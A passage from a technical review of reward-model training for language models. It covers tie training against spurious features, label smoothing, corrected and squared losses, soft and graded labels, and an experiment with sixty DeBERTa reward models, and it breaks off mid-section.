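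of their former size. With σ² five times λ₀, 20% ties reduce them to 0.44 and 50% ties to 0.17. Simulations with 8,000 pairs closely matched this formula.

The proof also assumes that adding ties doesn't strengthen the pull towards the spurious features. This matters when several of those features are correlated with each other. Suppose that length and lists have a correlation of 0.5 and equal weights, and neither is correlated with quality. Ties that differ only in length can push the length weight towards zero, but the list weight then rises by up to half because the model uses lists as a proxy for length. To reduce both weights, a developer needs ties that differ in both features.

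### Experiments with neural networks and hotels

To test the idea on a neural network, Moya and colleagues generated responses with a hidden quality, used a random network to mix their causal and spurious features, and trained a reward model on the result. Without ties, accuracy was about 25% on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed, and increasing the data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not improve it. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on these reversed pairs rose to about 70% once there was enough data, and accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall.

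The flat curve is good evidence that too little data wasn't the cause. But the task made the spurious features extremely informative. One of them appears to equal six times the quality plus noise of 0.15, which would measure quality about 13 times as precisely as the average of ten causal features with noise of 1. A model that best predicts the labels should rely on such a feature, so the experiment illustrates imperfect detection of quality.

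In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose the better of two hotels. True value depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, almost always improved with true value in the training data. The hotel labeled as better always had the higher true value. The researchers trained the model with DPO for one epoch on 5,000 comparisons, either alone or with added ties that made up 30% of the enlarged dataset.

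| Training data | Usual correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ties with little spurious contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Ties with strong spurious contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The model relied on irrelevant details even when it trained on each pair only once, so memorising repeated pairs can't explain this reliance. The two versions with ties had the same amount of data, so the stronger contrast accounts for the nearly ten-point difference between them on reversed pairs. In a separate sweep over five seeds, training with 10% ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs by 11.4 points, about half the gain from 50% ties.

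All of these results measure which response scores higher, and irrelevant details correlate with quality far more strongly in the hotel data than length does in real preference data. The results support the claim that training on ties lowers the relative weight of spurious features, but they don't measure how large a problem it is in ordinary reward models that some reliance on these features remains even with unlimited data.

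### Who decides that two responses are equal

In the hotel task the researchers knew each hotel's true value. With real responses, people or AI judges would have to decide which pairs are ties, and an evaluator who is impressed by length will make the same mistake there. Suppose that evaluators treat one unit of length as worth b units of quality. A pair that they call equal then consists of a longer response and a shorter one that is slightly better. If the model can detect quality, its margin on such pairs is zero when

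$$\frac{\theta_{\text{length}}}{\theta_{\text{quality}}}=b$$

These ties therefore push the relative weight of length towards the evaluators' own bias.

The researchers concede that tie training can't make a model better than the most careful judgments available, but it can remove weight on features that fool only quicker evaluators. For example, if a unit of length is worth 0.6 units of quality in the ordinary labels and 0.1 to careful evaluators, ties chosen by the careful evaluators pull the ratio towards 0.1. Since a small share of ties had a large effect in the hotel task, a developer might need the expensive, careful judgments for only part of the data.

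Choosing winners at random also avoids one source of bias. If evaluators had to pick the better response in each near-equal pair, even a slight preference for longer responses could decide many of their choices, and training on those choices could increase the length weight. Small differences in quality between the two responses matter less. When Moya and colleagues simulated near-ties whose causal features also differed slightly, the spurious weights still fell almost as predicted.

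Developers can avoid some of these judgments by editing one response to create another that should be equally good, for instance by changing only its formatting, though someone still has to check that the edit preserved quality. Existing datasets may also contain suitable pairs, such as the MultiPref comparisons that most annotators called a tie. The Bradley–Terry models that Zhang and colleagues tested still scored one response higher in those pairs, so many of those pairs would produce a useful gradient if used as ties in training.

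### Choosing ties under a budget

A tie with a margin of zero has no gradient, so adding it to the training data is a waste of computation. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October, ask which k ties from a larger pool reduce spurious reliance the most. They measure reliance by E, the average squared contribution of spurious features to the margin. They then train a model without ties and calculate how much a small amount of training on each tie j would lower E:

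$$A_j=\frac{1}{2N}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle\nabla_s E,\;K_s^{-1}d_j\big\rangle$$

N is the number of ordinary comparisons, $m_j$ is the tie's margin, and $d_j$ is its difference in spurious features. $K_s$ measures how strongly the ordinary comparisons resist a change in the spurious weights after the other weights have readjusted. The tanh term gives how strongly the tie pushes, and the term in angle brackets shows whether the push lowers E, so a tie with a large margin can still increase E.

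The influences of different ties add up as long as their total weight is small, so the best set of k ties is the k with the largest $A_j$. In a log-linear simulation with pools of 500 ties, the formula predicted the effects of single ties with an error of 4.2% and got the direction right for 99.8% of them.

Calculating influence for a language model takes a lot of compute and requires an estimate of its curvature. A rule that needs less compute ranks ties by their absolute margin m, which the developer can find by scoring both responses. If the spurious differences in the ties are normally distributed with the same pattern of correlations as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 12 times the expected influence of a tie with a margin of 0.5. Under this assumption, no other rule that uses only margins does better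 on average.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues tested the margin rule on a new version of the hotel task and on a safety dataset to which they had added emojis. The safe response was always the right answer and, in training, usually had more emojis. Each pool contained 2,000 ties, made by changing only the irrelevant details or removing the emojis. The table gives accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed, and the last column gives the change in accuracy on ordinary test pairs from training on the whole pool instead of no ties.

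| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties | Change on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% | +0.1 points |
| Llama 1B, emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen3 4B, hotels | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% | +1.5 points |
| Qwen3 4B, emojis | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% | −2.3 points |

The Llama results are averages over three seeds, while the Qwen results come from a single run. Selection helped in every case. Ranking by margins did about as well as estimating influence, except on emojis, where ranking by margins did better. The lower accuracy on ordinary emoji pairs is expected, because emojis predicted the labels in those pairs and training on ties led the model to ignore emojis.

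All of these ties required a known spurious feature that the researchers could edit. RRM, an earlier method, avoids this requirement by pairing two responses written for other prompts and treating them as tied for the current one. Such responses usually differ in substance as well as style, so training on them can also change the causal weights, and the guarantees for ties no longer apply.

In the hotel experiment, Llama's average squared margin on held-out ties was 27.4 after one epoch of training without ties, equivalent to a typical margin of 5.2. A margin that large implies 99.5% confidence that one of two equally good hotels is better. Starting afresh and training on all the ties reduced the typical margin to 0.7.

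When the researchers instead continued from the model that had already trained on the comparisons, accuracy on pairs with uninformative details rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the typical margin on ties also rose, to 5.7. The details had probably lost weight relative to the hotels' real qualities while all scores grew. The scores may have grown because the model trained on the same comparisons a second time.

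## Label smoothing and other limits on the margin

Tie training lowers the weight of particular features, but it doesn't stop the margins on ordinary comparisons from growing. Changing the loss so that a single comparison has a finite best margin addresses overconfidence more directly. The simplest method is label smoothing, which replaces the hard label 1 with a slightly lower target such as 0.9.

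### A finite best margin

If the target is 1 − ε, the loss for one comparison is

$$L_\varepsilon(m)=-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-m)=-\ln\sigma(m)+\varepsilon m$$

(In this section ε is the amount of smoothing, not the speed of memorisation as in the worked example.) The second form follows because ln σ(−m) equals ln σ(m) − m. Smoothing is therefore the ordinary loss plus a charge of ε for each unit of margin. The slope is σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero at

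$$m^*=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This best margin is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 2.9 for ε = 0.05. Below it, gradient descent raises the margin, though less strongly than with the ordinary loss. Above it, the gradient changes sign and training lowers the margin. At a margin of 4.6, for example, the ordinary loss still raises the margin with a gradient of magnitude 0.01, while the smoothed loss with ε = 0.1 lowers it with a gradient of magnitude 0.09. The smoothed loss on a pair rises without limit as the margin moves far enough in either direction, so training margins stay finite even on linearly separable data.

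The limit applies only to pairs in the training data. If a policy later writes a response much longer than any in the training set, the reward model can still score it far more than 2.2 points above the alternatives.

### One target for every pair

Label smoothing adjusts every label by the same amount, however clear the comparison is. Suppose that 99% of judges would prefer the winner of one pair and 55% the winner of another. The calibrated margins are 4.6 and 0.2. When ε is 0.1, a model that fits each pair separately gives both a margin of 2.2, which is too small for the first pair and much too large for the second.

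The model can still distinguish the two kinds of pair if it was trained on many similar examples with conflicting labels. When a share q of the labels favours response A, the average target for A is ε + (1 − 2ε)q. The fitted margins are then 2.11 for the 99% pairs and 0.16 for the 55% pairs, both below their calibrated values. Smoothing thus makes an otherwise calibrated reward model underconfident. Anthropic's helpfulness models followed the logistic curve closely after about one epoch, so smoothing would probably have made their probabilities less well calibrated.

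### Correcting for flipped labels

In a 2023 note, Eric Mitchell applied constant smoothing to DPO. The justification was that some labels are simply wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the same assumption, that a known share ε of labels has been flipped at random, but reach a loss with the opposite effect:

$$\hat L_\varepsilon(m)=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=-\ln\sigma(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

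Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. Smoothing adds a penalty for each unit of margin, whereas the corrected loss subtracts 0.125 per unit when ε = 0.1. Random flips make judges look more divided than they are. The correction undoes this, while smoothing adds more noise to labels that are already noisy.

The table compares the margins that the three losses produce with ε = 0.1. All but the last row assume many similar pairs.

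| Share of labels for A | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | no limit |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | no limit |
| One label, fitted separately | no limit | 2.20 | no limit |

Which column is correct depends on why the labels conflict. If one label in ten is an accidental click on the wrong response, then 70% of labels favoring A means that 75% of judges actually prefer A, and the corrected margin of 1.10 is calibrated. If the judges all chose the response they intended, the ordinary margin is calibrated.

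The correction is risky when a model can memorise its training labels. With ε = 0.1, the size of the loss gradient with respect to a single label's margin never falls below 0.125, so on separable data the margins grow linearly with training time instead of logarithmically. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by assuming that the weights stay within a fixed range. Under that and other assumptions, they show that the corrected loss needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as training on clean labels, which is 1.6 times for ε = 0.1 and 25 times for ε = 0.4.

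A third option is to use the exact likelihood of a flipped label:

$$-\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

A loss can account for mislabeled pairs by including the flip rate ε in the predicted probability of each label. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss because its average over noisy labels differs from the loss on clean labels. With unlimited data, however, it is minimized at the same margin as the corrected loss wherever that margin is finite. It also levels off at 2.3 (for ε = 0.1) when the model confidently disagrees with a label, so a probable labeling mistake eventually stops affecting the weights.

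Their experiments measured policy quality. In the first, the researchers flipped 40% of 10,000 training labels and trained a GPT-2 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The sentiment classifier that had supplied the original labels scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Loss | Policy trained directly with DPO | Policy trained with PPO on a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
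| Ordinary, flipped labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Smoothed, flipped labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrected, flipped labels | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Chowdhury and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar, but smoothing lowered the score in DPO and raised it when they trained a separate reward model. Smaller margins may partly explain the DPO result. If the smoothing also used ε = 0.4, a pair with an obvious winner would have a margin of only 0.08, compared with 0.41 under the ordinary loss, so the policy would barely move from its starting point.

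On Anthropic's dialogue data, with no added flips, the corrected loss again did best, raising a Llama 2 policy's win rate by 51.2%, against 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for smoothing. The researchers chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for the corrected loss and used the same value for smoothing, which may have disadvantaged smoothing.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) is more favourable to smoothing. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the paper used the same smoothed loss for reward models and found that smoothing beat ordinary RLHF on noisy data.

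### A squared loss with a fixed target

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain why unlimited margins are especially harmful to a policy. If one response wins every comparison in the data, the margin that best fits the data is infinite. As in the three-response example, this margin outweighs the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, whatever the value of β.

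This can happen even when judges disagree. If 80% of judges prefer a response, three independent judges will all choose it about half the time, and a label from a single judge is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF has some protection because real reward models underfit and never reach infinite scores. DPO loses that protection because it has no separate reward model. By the same argument, a reward model that trains for many epochs on the same pairs would gradually lose it too.

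Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The variable h is the change in the log-probability ratio of the preferred and rejected responses since the start of training. Multiplying h by β turns it into a margin in DPO's reward units, where the target is always 0.5. If a share q of judges prefers A, the best margin for an isolated pair is q − 0.5. This margin grows linearly with the vote share instead of the log-odds, so a change from 98% to 99% raises it by the same amount as a change from 50% to 51%.

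Suppose that the starting policy produces two responses equally often and that one always wins. After IPO training, the policy produces the winner 62% of the time if β is 1 and 99.3% of the time if β is 0.1. DPO would reach 100% for either value of β. With label smoothing, DPO's result also depends on β. If ε is 0.1 and β is 1, the policy would produce the winner 90% of the time.

The evidence from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues comes from very small simulations that test control over the policy and contain no language. In one, a policy chose among three actions after a single comparison of each pair. DPO converged on the top action at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed close to the starting policy when the penalty was strong. In the film-review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, IPO scored 0.82 with 40% of labels flipped, below ordinary DPO, so limiting the margin doesn't by itself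 correct wrong labels.

### Soft labels from estimated preference strength

A developer could avoid the single target by estimating how clear each comparison is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. They call a pair's average margin across the ten models its preference strength. On Anthropic's training data, about a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average gave a higher score to the response the judge rejected.

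To check this measure, they sorted validation pairs by strength into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 to choose the better responses. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the human labels in the strongest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the weakest group. New reward models trained only on the weakest fifth of the training data did worse than chance. When they flipped those labels, the pairs were about as useful as normal data.

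Their most complete method uses the preference strength s to set a soft label for each pair:

$$L=-\sigma(s)\ln\sigma(m)-\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\ln\sigma(-m)$$

The best margin is exactly s. The target can be 4 for an obvious win, 0.1 for a near tie and negative for a probable labelling error. Unlike iterative data smoothing, this method fixes the targets before the final model starts training.

The weakness is that the targets come from ordinary reward models. If the models are linear and there is enough varied data, the new model's feature weights are the average of the ten models' weights. Averaging reduces differences that come from the order of the data, but if all ten models give too much weight to length, the new one will too.

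Wang and colleagues also tested a method called an adaptive margin, which despite its name doesn't limit margins. It subtracts s from the margin inside the logistic function:

$$L=-\ln\sigma(m-s)$$

(Their printed equation places s outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training.) With a strength of 3, a pair that already has a margin of 3 still has an error of 0.5, so training pushes the scores further apart, and no finite margin is optimal. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form for role-playing dialogue, with a margin based on the probability that the reward model's own language model assigns to each response. It reports a 13% improvement over the ordinary loss in ranking preferences, which is evidence only about accuracy.

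With ordinary training on Anthropic's data, accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell. Soft labels and label flipping kept accuracy stable. Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 policies with each reward model and had GPT-4 compare their outputs with those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. The table gives wins and losses on 100 prompts of each kind, and the rest are mostly ties.

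| Training of the reward model | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries, same domain | Summaries, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength-based soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |
| Flipped labels on weak pairs | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |

It isn't clear that limiting the margin caused these gains. On harmful prompts, flipping suspicious labels worked almost as well as soft labels. On summaries from the same domain, the adaptive margin did just as well, even though it enlarges margins.

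In the experiments, the policy trained with soft labels averaged 386 tokens per answer on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 338 for the ordinary policy. This is only indirect evidence about the weight on length, since a policy can write longer answers for good reasons, but it gives no sign that soft labels reduced that weight.

### Graded labels from annotators

Annotators can also supply soft labels by grading how much better one response is than the other. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference. Meta treated the two strongest ratings as equal and dropped the comparisons rated at either of the two weaker levels.

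Liu and colleagues instead convert each grade into a number between 0 and 1 and use it as the target in the Bradley–Terry loss. On a five-level scale, the targets for the first response are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They require only that the average target for a pair equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

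If the condition holds, the best margin with unlimited data is the calibrated one, so graded labels avoid the underconfidence that smoothing causes. They also have less random variation. Suppose 80% of people prefer a response. A hard label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. With a tie option, annotators could satisfy the condition by choosing 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which reduces the variance to 0.06. With five levels, the variance could be as low as 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise.

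Annotators may find the condition hard to meet. A response with one small spelling mistake is only slightly worse than the corrected version, yet nearly everyone would prefer the corrected one. An annotator who grades the size of the difference would enter 0.75, although the right target is close to 1. The method also keeps a target of 1 for the top grade, so no finite margin is optimal there, and a model that memorises those labels can still become overconfident.

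In the experiments, reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate, both on data like the training set and on other data. Replacing some of the clear preferences with ties also improved accuracy, even though the total number of comparisons stayed the same.

### A variational reward model

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (February 2026) limit the margin with a penalty on certainty. Their reward model reads several example comparisons before it scores a response, so users can change its preferences without retraining it. For each pair of responses, the model predicts a Beta distribution (a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) for the chance that the first response is better. The mean of the distribution is the usual σ(m), and a second output determines how concentrated it is.

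The loss has two parts. One rewards the model for giving the observed winner a high probability. The other is λ times the KL divergence between the predicted distribution and a uniform one, which treats every probability as equally likely. The best mean and margin for a single label are

$$\mu^*=\frac{1+1/\lambda}{2+1/\lambda},\qquad m^*=\ln\!\Big(1+\frac1\lambda\Big)$$

With λ = 1, the best mean is 2/3, the standard Bayesian estimate after one win, starting from a uniform prior. With λ = 0.1, the label counts as ten wins, and the best margin is 2.4.

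The variational penalty gives the same best margin as label smoothing with ε = 1/(2 + 1/λ), or 0.083 for λ = 0.1, including for pairs on which judges disagree. When a margin is already too large, smoothing lowers it with a push of at most ε, while the variational penalty pushes harder as the probability approaches 1. At a margin of 7 with the best concentration, the penalty's push is about 9, compared with 0.08 for the equivalent smoothing.

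During training, Hong and colleagues divide λ by the number of example comparisons, so the limit on the margin loosens as that number grows. With λ = 0.1 and 16 examples, the best margin is 5.1. They conclude that a finite best margin is guaranteed to prevent overoptimization. That conclusion is too strong, because a model with finite margins can still rank responses wrongly.

In their ablation with 32 examples, the reported calibration error fell from 0.26 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to 0.10 with the penalty. The researchers reversed a share r of the example comparisons and measured how close the model came to choosing the reversed preference in the same share of test pairs. This error doesn't compare the model's probabilities with frequencies, so a calibrated model can score badly on it. If 30% of the examples are reversed, a calibrated model might give the usual preference a probability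 of 70% in every test pair, and would then choose it every time. Such a model would have an average error of about 0.18 over the tested values of r, worse than the reported 0.10. The experiment is therefore evidence that the penalty makes choices respond more gradually to the examples, rather than evidence that it improves calibration.

Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as an ordinary reward model without examples (70.2%). A small model trained with the variational rewards solved 53.8% of problems on a mathematics benchmark, against 51.4% with an ordinary reward model. The two reward models had different base models, so the loss may not explain the difference. The researchers also multiplied each response's score by a confidence value, which can change the order of responses. For example, a response with a score of −1 and a confidence of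 3 gets a reward of −3, so it ranks below a response with a score of −2 and a confidence of 1, which gets −2.

### Effects on feature weights

None of these studies measured feature weights, but a later experiment with sixty reward models tests soft labels on responses with edited surface features. The table shows the effect each loss would have in the earlier example, where lists win 60% of comparisons and correctness wins 90%. It assumes unlimited data and pairs that differ in only one feature.

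| Method | Best margin for one label | Correctness weight divided by list weight | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | no limit | 5.4 | – |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.7 | Accuracy, policy quality |
| Corrected loss, ε = 0.1 | no limit | no limit | Policy quality |
| Squared loss | 0.5 | 4.0 | Policy behaviour, policy quality |
| Strength-based soft labels | average margin of ten models | same as in those models | Accuracy, policy quality |
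| Graded labels | 1.1 for "slightly better", no limit for "better" | 5.4 | Accuracy |
| Variational penalty, λ = 0.1, one example | 2.4 | 4.8 | Accuracy, response to examples, policy quality |

Label smoothing, the squared loss and the variational penalty all compress large margins more than small ones, so they shrink the correctness weight by a larger factor than the list weight. The model becomes less confident but relies slightly more on lists relative to correctness. When all margins are small, smoothing multiplies every weight by about 1 − 2ε. The equation Σθ = 2μ from the analysis of spurious correlations becomes Σθ = 2(1 − 2ε)μ, so a spurious feature keeps the same weight relative to the other features.

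Smoothing is more useful when a model memorises its data. In the worked example, where the longer response won 70% of pairs, the weight on length reached 2.43 under the ordinary loss and was still rising. With ε = 0.1, it first settles at 0.66, then rises to 0.88 as the model memorises the pairs, and stops there because every training margin has reached 2.2. The calibrated weight is 0.85, but the close match is a coincidence, since with ε = 0.05 the weight would end at 1.18.

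Label smoothing limits the scale of the weights but not their ratio. In the example with two features that agreed with 80% and 60% of labels, the calibrated weights were 1.39 and 0.41. With ε = 0.1, they become 1.28 and 0.29 once the model has fully memorised the labels. The ratio of the second weight to the first falls from 0.29 to 0.22, the value that ordinary training approaches if it runs indefinitely.

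Smoothing does correct relative weights when one feature predicts every label and another agrees with only 70% of them. Under the ordinary loss, the partial feature kept a weight of 0.42 because the gradients became too small to remove it. With smoothing, the pairs on which the two features agree pass the target margin first and start to pull the partial feature's weight down. The pairs on which they disagree are still below the target and also pull it down. Training ends with all the weight on the fully predictive feature.

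## Sixty reward models trained on softened labels

In theory, mild label smoothing shrinks all of a reward model's weights by a similar factor. An experiment in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) can test this. They trained sixty reward models, edited surface features of responses, and measured how much the scores changed. They also checked whether softened labels had made the models less sensitive to the edits or had only shrunk all the scores.

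### Models, data and edits

Every model starts from DeBERTa-v3-base, a 12-layer text encoder described in *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021). Lin and colleagues added an output layer that gives a single score, and trained each model for one epoch on 99,926 comparisons from sources that include UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. They used five training objectives:

- the plain Bradley–Terry loss
- NormBT, which gives more weight to pairs with similar hidden states
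- the sum-to-zero penalty on average scores
- DARM, which also trains the model to tell a response's true prompt from altered versions of it
- APLOT, which subtracts a different amount from each pair's margin

Four kinds of labels and three random seeds for each objective make sixty models in total. The test set contains 22,561 comparisons whose prompts do not appear in the training data.

Content edits lengthen a response, cut it to about 55% of its length, or add wording that is positive, negative, agreeing or disagreeing. Formatting edits put the response in a blockquote or add a heading or a label, and can be undone exactly. An edit's effect is the edited response's score minus the original's, which is how one would estimate a feature weight in a neural network. Lin and colleagues average the absolute value of this effect and divide it by the hard-label model's average margin. A reduction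 of 0.05 therefore means that the average effect shrank by 5% of that margin.

Cutting a response almost in half can remove useful content, and a good reward model should give a lower score when it does. Nobody judged the quality of the edited responses, and the absolute values don't show whether an edit raised or lowered a model's score. Formatting edits are the better test of spurious weight because they leave the wording unchanged.

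### Three ways to place the same softening

The softening of a label is the amount by which its target falls short of 1. Lin and colleagues set it with a separate logistic regression that estimates the probability $a$ that the winning response is better. The target is

$$y=0.9+0.1\,a$$

Since $a$ lies between 0.05 and 0.95, the target lies between 0.905 and 0.995. The regression uses DeBERTa's internal representation of the two responses as well as their length, sentiment and agreement, but only the part based on the representation enters $a$. The average softening is 0.0405, and the three kinds of softened labels distribute it differently:

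- **Matched labels** give each pair its own softening, so a label that surprises the regression gets a lower target.
- **Uniform labels** give every pair from the same data source the average softening for that source.
- **Shuffled labels** keep all the individual softening values but move them to other pairs from the same source.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, made a similar comparison with image classifiers. At the same average softening of 15%, targets from a previously trained network gave higher accuracy than uniformly softened targets in every experiment, and generally better calibration. Assigning the softening at random did not significantly improve results. Their networks trained for 150 or 200 epochs, so they had far more chance to memorise labels than a reward model trained for one epoch.

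Suppose a reward model is trained on many similar pairs in which a share $q$ of the labels favours response A, and let $a$ now be the regression's probability for A. Uniform labels amount to ordinary label smoothing, with ε equal to the average softening, so the average target for A is again $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)q$. With matched labels, the average target is $0.9q+0.1a$.

Matched labels leave the calibrated margin unchanged if the regression is exactly right ($a=q$), and shrink it somewhat if the regression's estimate is too close to 0.5. For example, with $q=0.9$ and $a=0.7$, the best margin is 2.20 with hard labels, 1.99 with matched labels and 1.88 with uniform labels.

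Shuffled labels should have the same effect as uniform ones. For all five objectives, the loss on a pair is linear in its target, so averaging over random shuffles gives exactly the uniform loss. Any difference between the uniform and shuffled models should therefore be mostly chance, which makes it a check on how noisy the experiment is.

### Margins and edit responses under plain Bradley–Terry

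The table gives averages over three seeds for the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The accuracy intervals are 95% intervals, widened to allow for multiple comparisons.

| Labels | Margin retained | Reduction in response to content edits | Reduction in response to formatting edits | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.83 | 0.067 | 0.040 | −0.09 (−0.66 to +0.49) |
| Matched | 0.90 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.00 (−0.56 to +0.52) |
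| Shuffled | 0.82 | 0.102 | 0.050 | +0.07 (−0.43 to +0.60) |

All three kinds of softened labels reduced both the margins and the response to edits, and none changed accuracy by as much as one percentage point. A common rescaling would also reduce both margins and edit responses, so the smaller edit responses alone don't show that smoothing makes a reward model less sensitive to surface features.

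The margins shrank about as much as the uniform formula predicts. The hard-label models' margins averaged about 1.5 in size. If they were normally distributed and roughly calibrated, uniform softening of 4% would multiply their average size by 0.83, which matches the observed figure.

Matched labels kept larger margins than the others under all five objectives.

| Objective | Accuracy with hard labels | Margin retained, uniform | Margin retained, matched | Margin retained, shuffled |
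|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| NormBT | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | 74.6% | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| APLOT | 73.7% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| DARM | 73.6% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

(None of the four alternatives improved on plain Bradley–Terry's accuracy with hard labels.)

The advantage of matched labels comes mainly from clear pairs. Lin and colleagues split the test pairs in half by the regression's confidence in the recorded winner. In the upper half, where the hard-label Bradley–Terry models were right 90% of the time, matched labels preserved 0.123 more margin than shuffled ones. In the lower half, where accuracy was 57%, the difference was 0.033. Uniform and shuffled labels soften obvious wins as much as doubtful ones, and obvious wins have the largest margins, so they can lose the most.

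As expected, uniform and shuffled labels retained similar margins under most objectives. The difference between their effects on content edits under Bradley–Terry (0.067 for uniform labels and 0.102 for shuffled) is probably due to chance. When Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with three new random shuffles, shuffled labels reduced the response to content edits by 0.036 more than matched labels did, with an interval from −0.033 to 0.093. The corresponding difference for uniform labels was 0.030.

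The order can also change with the loss. Under NormBT, matched labels reduced the response to content edits by 0.033 more than uniform labels did. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't assume a smoothing method will work the same way under another loss.

### The rescaling control

To separate a common rescaling from a change in relative weight, Lin and colleagues took each hard-label model and multiplied all its scores by one factor, $c$. They chose $c$ on 11,026 test pairs so that the model's average margin matched that of the softened model, then compared the two models' responses to edits on different prompts:

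$$\text{extra reduction}=\frac{\text{average of }\big(c\,|\Delta_{\text{hard}}|-|\Delta_{\text{soft}}|\big)}{\text{average margin of the hard-label model}}$$

Here Δ is the change in score caused by an edit. For example, a hard-label model might have an average margin of 1.5 and a score that changes by 0.30 when someone adds a heading. If a softened model's average margin is 0.83 times as large, multiplying the hard-label model's scores by 0.83 gives the two models the same average margin and reduces the heading's effect to about 0.25. If the heading's effect in the softened model is also 0.25, smoothing has only rescaled the scores. If it is 0.20, the heading has lost relative weight, and the extra reduction, as a fraction of the hard-label model's average margin, is 0.05/1.5, or 0.033.

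The table gives the extra reductions under plain Bradley–Terry. A negative number means the softened model responded more strongly than the rescaled hard-label model.

| Labels | Content edits | Formatting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.014 (−0.036 to +0.004) | +0.004 (−0.021 to +0.027) |
| Matched | −0.013 (−0.032 to +0.013) | +0.015 (−0.003 to +0.040) |
| Shuffled | +0.016 (−0.001 to +0.041) | +0.013 (−0.008 to +0.041) |

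Every interval includes zero, so the experiment found no clear effect beyond common rescaling. The evidence against a further effect is strongest for uniform labels and content edits, where the interval's upper limit for the extra reduction is 0.004, a small part of the total reduction of 0.067. The evidence is weaker for formatting, where the upper limit is 0.027, about two thirds of the total reduction of 0.040. Smoothing could therefore still have lowered the relative weight of formatting by a meaningful amount.

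Uniform and shuffled labels should have the same average effect, so averaging their results gives a steadier estimate. The average extra reduction is 0.001 for content edits and 0.009 for formatting edits, compared with average total reductions of 0.084 and 0.045. Common rescaling therefore accounts for about 99% of the effect on content edits and 80% on formatting edits. These shares are approximate because the totals come from all the edits, while the control uses about half of them.

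The models' predictions support the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues used temperature scaling to correct the scale of each model's scores, then measured its log loss on new pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, the loss was between 0.513 and 0.515 with all four kinds of labels, so softened labels made practically no difference to how well the corrected models predicted preferences.

### Extra reductions under APLOT

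Lin and colleagues report the same control for one other objective, APLOT, from Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*. Its loss is

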